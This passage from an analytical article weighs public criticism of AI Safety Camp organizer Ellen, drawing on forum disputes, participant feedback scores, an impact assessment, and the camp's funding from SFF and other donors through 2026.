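Most of the public criticism of Ellen appeared in discussions of the camp's fundraising appeals in early 2024 and January 2025. Ellen, Linsefors and several former participants answered it there.

### Ellen's judgment of research

In early 2024, Thomas Kwa estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for declining to support the camp. He also questioned whether Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen had promoted essays by Forrest Landry that Paul Christiano had dismissed. Kwa considered this directly relevant to an organizer's job, especially since some of the camp's projects were about Landry's work.

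Ellen asked Kwa to consider whether his answer to Christiano was well reasoned, instead of relying on Christiano's verdict. He added that SFF had given Landry $170,000 and that Anders Sandberg had discussed the argument in depth for six hours. But he admitted that he should not have shared some of the essays, which were too unpolished to guide readers through the reasoning. The grant and Sandberg's interest show that some people in the field thought the argument worth examining, but they are weak evidence of how well Ellen judges other people's projects.

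Lucius Bushnaq defended the camp but not the argument. He called AISC6 fantastic and thought he might never have worked in AI safety without it. He gave the camp €5,000 when he heard it had no funding, and donated again for AISC11. His experience shows that the camp can work well under an organizer whose technical views he rejects. However, mentors chose the research problems at AISC6, so Ellen had less influence over them than he has had since. The AISC9 projects seemed no worse on average to Bushnaq, though he had looked at them only briefly.

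In January 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that Ellen was the main reason he did not support the camp, and that he would otherwise have considered filling the funding gap himself. He thought it reasonable to want to stop AI, but he found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and thought Ellen was very confident about things that were wrong.

Ellen asked for specifics, warning that readers would take such a judgment at face value from someone with authority on the forum. Habryka replied that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen feedback on his views. Bushnaq's account partly supports this. He said that he and Quintin Pope had both tried, and that he stopped because continuing felt pointless. Ellen answered that finding an argument unconvincing does not show what is wrong with it, and that he had kept investigating Bushnaq's objections after Bushnaq left the discussion.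 That is a fair point in a technical debate, but donors cannot wait for the debate to end, and they can reasonably give weight to people who have studied the argument.

### People who might stay away

Linsefors doubted that Ellen put many people off joining. Habryka said he had heard at least three or four conversations in which people had serious hesitations about the camp because of Ellen, and that he would advise against taking part for the same reason. He did not say whether these people worried about their reputations or expected a bad experience.

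Applications to join teams nearly doubled between AISC8 and AISC10, so any such effect was too small to stop the camp from growing. But Habryka was talking about well-informed people he already knew, while the camp mostly attracts newcomers. Ellen's reputation could discourage experienced researchers from leading projects even as total applications rise.

Linsefors agreed that Ellen's image was a problem with donors, and wrote that it was the only obstacle to funding the organizers knew of. But she also wrote that there would be no camp without him. She suggested that donors worried about being associated with him give anonymously, as some had done before.

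### The bar for projects

In January 2025, a former participant who had founded an AI safety group in Hungary wrote a post about why the camp struggled to raise money. He thought its record was excellent but its standards for project leads were probably too low. He argued that the weakest projects made the camp less prestigious and could put off the most capable leads. He had not studied the projects himself and relied on people he considered knowledgeable.

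Linsefors replied that the camp's purpose was to start worthwhile projects that would not otherwise happen, not to attract well-known researchers, who can find collaborators without it. Her reply answers the argument about prestige, but a newcomer can still lose three months to a weak project. She acknowledged that one participant had regretted joining for this reason, although many others had told her how useful the camp was.

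Chris Leong, who took part in AISC4 and later led a project, also wanted stricter selection. In a comment on AI Safety Camp's fundraiser for AISC11, he argued that newcomers need strong examples of how a project could make a difference, because they are still learning to judge this. Linsefors answered that every project already had to explain its impact convincingly.

Other project leads thought the low bar was useful. Tristan Williams believed he had too little experience to lead a project at SPAR, a similar part-time program, whereas AI Safety Camp had judged him largely on his idea. Two people on his team then moved into AI safety work, and at least one said the project had played a significant part. Ariel Gil, whose work at AI Standards Lab began at the camp, said such ideas might not meet a funder's bar at first. Stricter selection would probably remove some weak projects, but it could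 also exclude leads like Williams.

### What funders have said

Few funders have explained their decisions in public, and some of the best-known explanations are guesses by other people.

In December 2023, the organizers reported that the evaluator of their last applications to both SFF and the LTFF had been too busy to assess them properly. He guessed that he was "not super interested" in most of the projects, or in the stream on not building uncontrollable AI. His view concerned the program as a whole, and he apparently did not mention Ellen's judgment.

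In 2024, SFF's advisers gave the camp $30,000 in early grants, but it received nothing in the main round. One adviser strongly supported the camp and wanted it to get much more. The camp was also told that SFF had about 100 projects to consider and that money was tighter because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the rationalist community, the movement around LessWrong.

The January 2025 post claimed that Ellen's public stances would make it "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund the camp. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that the leaders' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in the decision, and that protests alone were unlikely to be a significant factor for any program of this kind. The post's author then added a link to the correction. In the reply, the team head did not say why Open Philanthropy had turned the camp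 down, or whether Ellen's technical arguments had mattered.

Ellen himself guessed that the camp did not fit Open Philanthropy's grant programs because it was not tied to a university and did not select heavily for people who seemed highly talented. He also thought his online criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had not helped. He stood by the criticism but called it "quite in your face" and wanted to word such things more carefully. He had heard that another organization had chosen research topics to suit a funder, which he and Linsefors were not willing to do.

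Some donors object to the cause Ellen supports rather than to his reasoning. Austin Chen was hesitant to fund efforts to stop or pause AI because he found the idea polarizing, and he thought it might even be good for AGI to arrive sooner. Replacing Ellen with someone who had better arguments might not change Chen's mind.

Funders may also have doubted the camp before Ellen became controversial. After talking to Linsefors, Bushnaq wrote that the usual funders had been very skeptical since the first edition, when most people said the field did not need training programs.

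### The proposal to fund the streams separately

The January 2025 post recommended raising money separately for technical research and for advocacy. Some donors would support only one, and people who work for governments might find it risky to lead a project at an organization that also campaigns to pause AI. Ellen could run the advocacy side or turn it into a separate organization. The author had done something similar in Hungary, where two organizations shared an operations team but raised money from different funders.

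Ellen opposed this for three reasons. He feared the organizers would split into factions, each raising money for itself, which would damage the camp's collaborative spirit. He was uncomfortable with any arrangement that might pay him and Kralisch differently. He also saw little sense in tying their salaries to their streams, since they shared so much of their work.

The last reason is the strongest, because a donor who paid only for technical research would still be paying for some of the work that keeps the Stop/Pause projects running. But the camp could keep separate budgets by splitting shared costs according to the number of projects on each side, and the two organizers could agree to equal pay whichever side raised more. Linsefors's simpler objection was that "pretending to be two different programs" would not help much, since donors would still know who ran them.

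The camp later adopted a limited version of this. In the donation drive before AISC11, AI Safety Camp let people who gave at least $5,000 choose an area of work to fund, while salaries stayed in a separate fund. The two donors known to have used this option both chose Stop/Pause projects. Two donors are too few to prove much, but there was no sign of others waiting to fund technical research once it was separate from Ellen's stream.

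### Whether the camp got worse

Habryka said he had heard from many people close to the camp that it had declined. He thought the last few editions had been negative overall, though he was not very confident. Bushnaq, who also considered himself close to the camp, had not heard this. He and Linsefors asked for details, but Habryka did not give any in the public discussion.

Linsefors suggested that Habryka might dislike many of the projects because the camp accepts so many different kinds. She also noted that he had stopped giving the camp grants around the time funding fell across the field.

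The best available figures are the feedback scores in AI Safety Camp's statistics. Participants used a scale of 10 to rate how likely they were to recommend the camp, and a scale of 5 for the other two questions.

| Edition | Forms | Participants, with leads | Would recommend | Satisfied with camp | Satisfied with own productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC4 | 19 | 24 | 8.44 | 3.83 | 3.33 |
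| AISC5 | 19 | 22 | 8.21 | 4.16 | 3.32 |
| AISC6 | 19 | 45 | 8.68 | 4.16 | 3.53 |
| AISC8 | 34 | 79 | 7.56 | 3.88 | 3.50 |
| AISC9 | 44 | 146 | 8.30 | 4.05 | 3.48 |

The camp collected no forms at AISC7, and the statistics have no separate feedback for AISC10.

The recommendation score fell by more than a point at AISC8, then regained most of it at AISC9. If individual ratings typically varied by about two points, the gap between AISC6 and AISC9 could easily be chance, but the drop at AISC8 may well have been real. The change from mentors to project leads could explain the drop. Ellen organized all five of these editions, and his separate stream began at AISC9, when the score rose, so the scores are not evidence that he caused the drop.

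The scores have two weaknesses as evidence against Habryka. Fewer than a third of the people at AISC9 filled in the form, and those who enjoyed the camp may have been more likely to do so. Newcomers can also enjoy a project that an experienced researcher would consider useless.

Follow-up grants are a rough measure of what outside funders thought of the research. By January 2025, the camp had counted about $1.4 million in grants to projects that began there. One AISC8 project on policy proposals for high-risk AI received $594,000 of this, compared with $135,000 for all AISC6 projects. AISC9 projects had received only $20,000, but they had finished less than a year earlier. AI Safety Camp (2025) later reported that AISC10 projects had also led to papers, follow-up grants and full-time jobs. These results do not show a general decline, although one project accounts for most of the money since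 AISC7.

### The Arb Research assessment

The organizers commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to study the camp's impact. Arb's preliminary estimate was that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. AI Safety Camp cited this estimate in its appeal for AISC10.

Arb was not fully independent of the camp. AI Safety Camp lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations at the camp, and says two of Arb's founders are alumni. Ellen agreed that this was a valid concern and advised taking the report "with a grain of salt". He said that Gavin, one of Arb's leaders, had deliberately stood back and appointed Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, as the main evaluator. Misha, also at Arb, had taken part in early editions of the camp.

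Arb's method may matter more than these ties. Arb mostly asked alumni what they thought of the camp and what they had done since. Many may not know whether they would have entered the field without the camp, and Linsefors called this difficult to evaluate.

In his final report, Ellen put AISC10's spending at $189,000, including $110,000 for three organizers' salaries and $76,000 for stipends. To match Arb's estimated cost per new researcher, AISC10 would need to have produced between 6 and 16 from its 187 participants and project leads. That is plausible for a program whose participants often want to change careers. But Arb's study came before AISC10, so it cannot show whether recent editions have become better or worse.

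### Money for AISC11 and AISC12

The camp has raised more money since the January 2025 dispute than its small public fundraisers suggest.

| Source | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| AISC11 fundraiser on Manifund | $45,185 | None |
| SFF grant, 2025 | $90,000 | None |
| Donation drive before AISC11 | $20,000 | $15,000 for Stop/Pause projects |
| AISC12 fundraiser on Manifund | $40,290 | None |
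| SFF matching offer, 2025 | Up to $110,000 | Equal donations by 31 March 2026 |
| SFF grants, 2026 | $227,000 | None |
| SFF matching offer, 2026 | Up to $28,000 | Outside donations |

The AISC11 fundraiser reached its $40,000 target despite the public dispute, but it would have fallen short without two gifts totaling $32,020.

The camp's 2025 award from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) came entirely from the three evaluators on its "Freedom Track". They recommended $200,000, including the matching offer, while the main and fairness tracks recommended nothing, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Two of the three evaluators are known: Zvi Mowshowitz, who had publicly recommended the camp, and Nell Watson, who had run projects there. SFF did not publish reasons, so evaluators on the other tracks could have had doubts about Ellen, a low opinion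 of the projects or other priorities.

The camp probably did not claim all of the matching money. The drive before AISC11 left $90,000 available when the camp opened its AISC12 fundraiser in January 2026. One donor then gave $40,000, and in March the camp announced that $50,000 was left. Manifund records only small gifts after that. *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that the Survival and Flourishing Fund matches partial amounts, as long as it owes at least $10,000 for the quarter. The camp has not announced a final figure, but the match probably came to about $60,000.

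Counting the matching money for the $40,000 gift, the AISC12 fundraiser would have raised about $80,000, well short of the $126,000 the camp wanted for basic costs. The 2026 grants more than closed this gap. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $90,000 from Jaan Tallinn, its longtime donor, and $137,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz's grant shows that the camp can win large grants with Ellen as one of its two coordinators, but it does not mean that Open Philanthropy has changed its mind, because the recommendation came from SFF's evaluators.

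The grants alone exceed both what the camp spent on AISC10 and the $180,000 at which it said it would look for another organizer. If AISC12 does not open in January, lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason, unless SFF's donors have not yet paid.

The camp now depends heavily on SFF. If the match came to $60,000, SFF's donors have provided or promised about $377,000 since the start of 2025, compared with about $105,000 from other donors in these fundraisers. The LTFF can no longer fund the camp because its managers have decided to close it.
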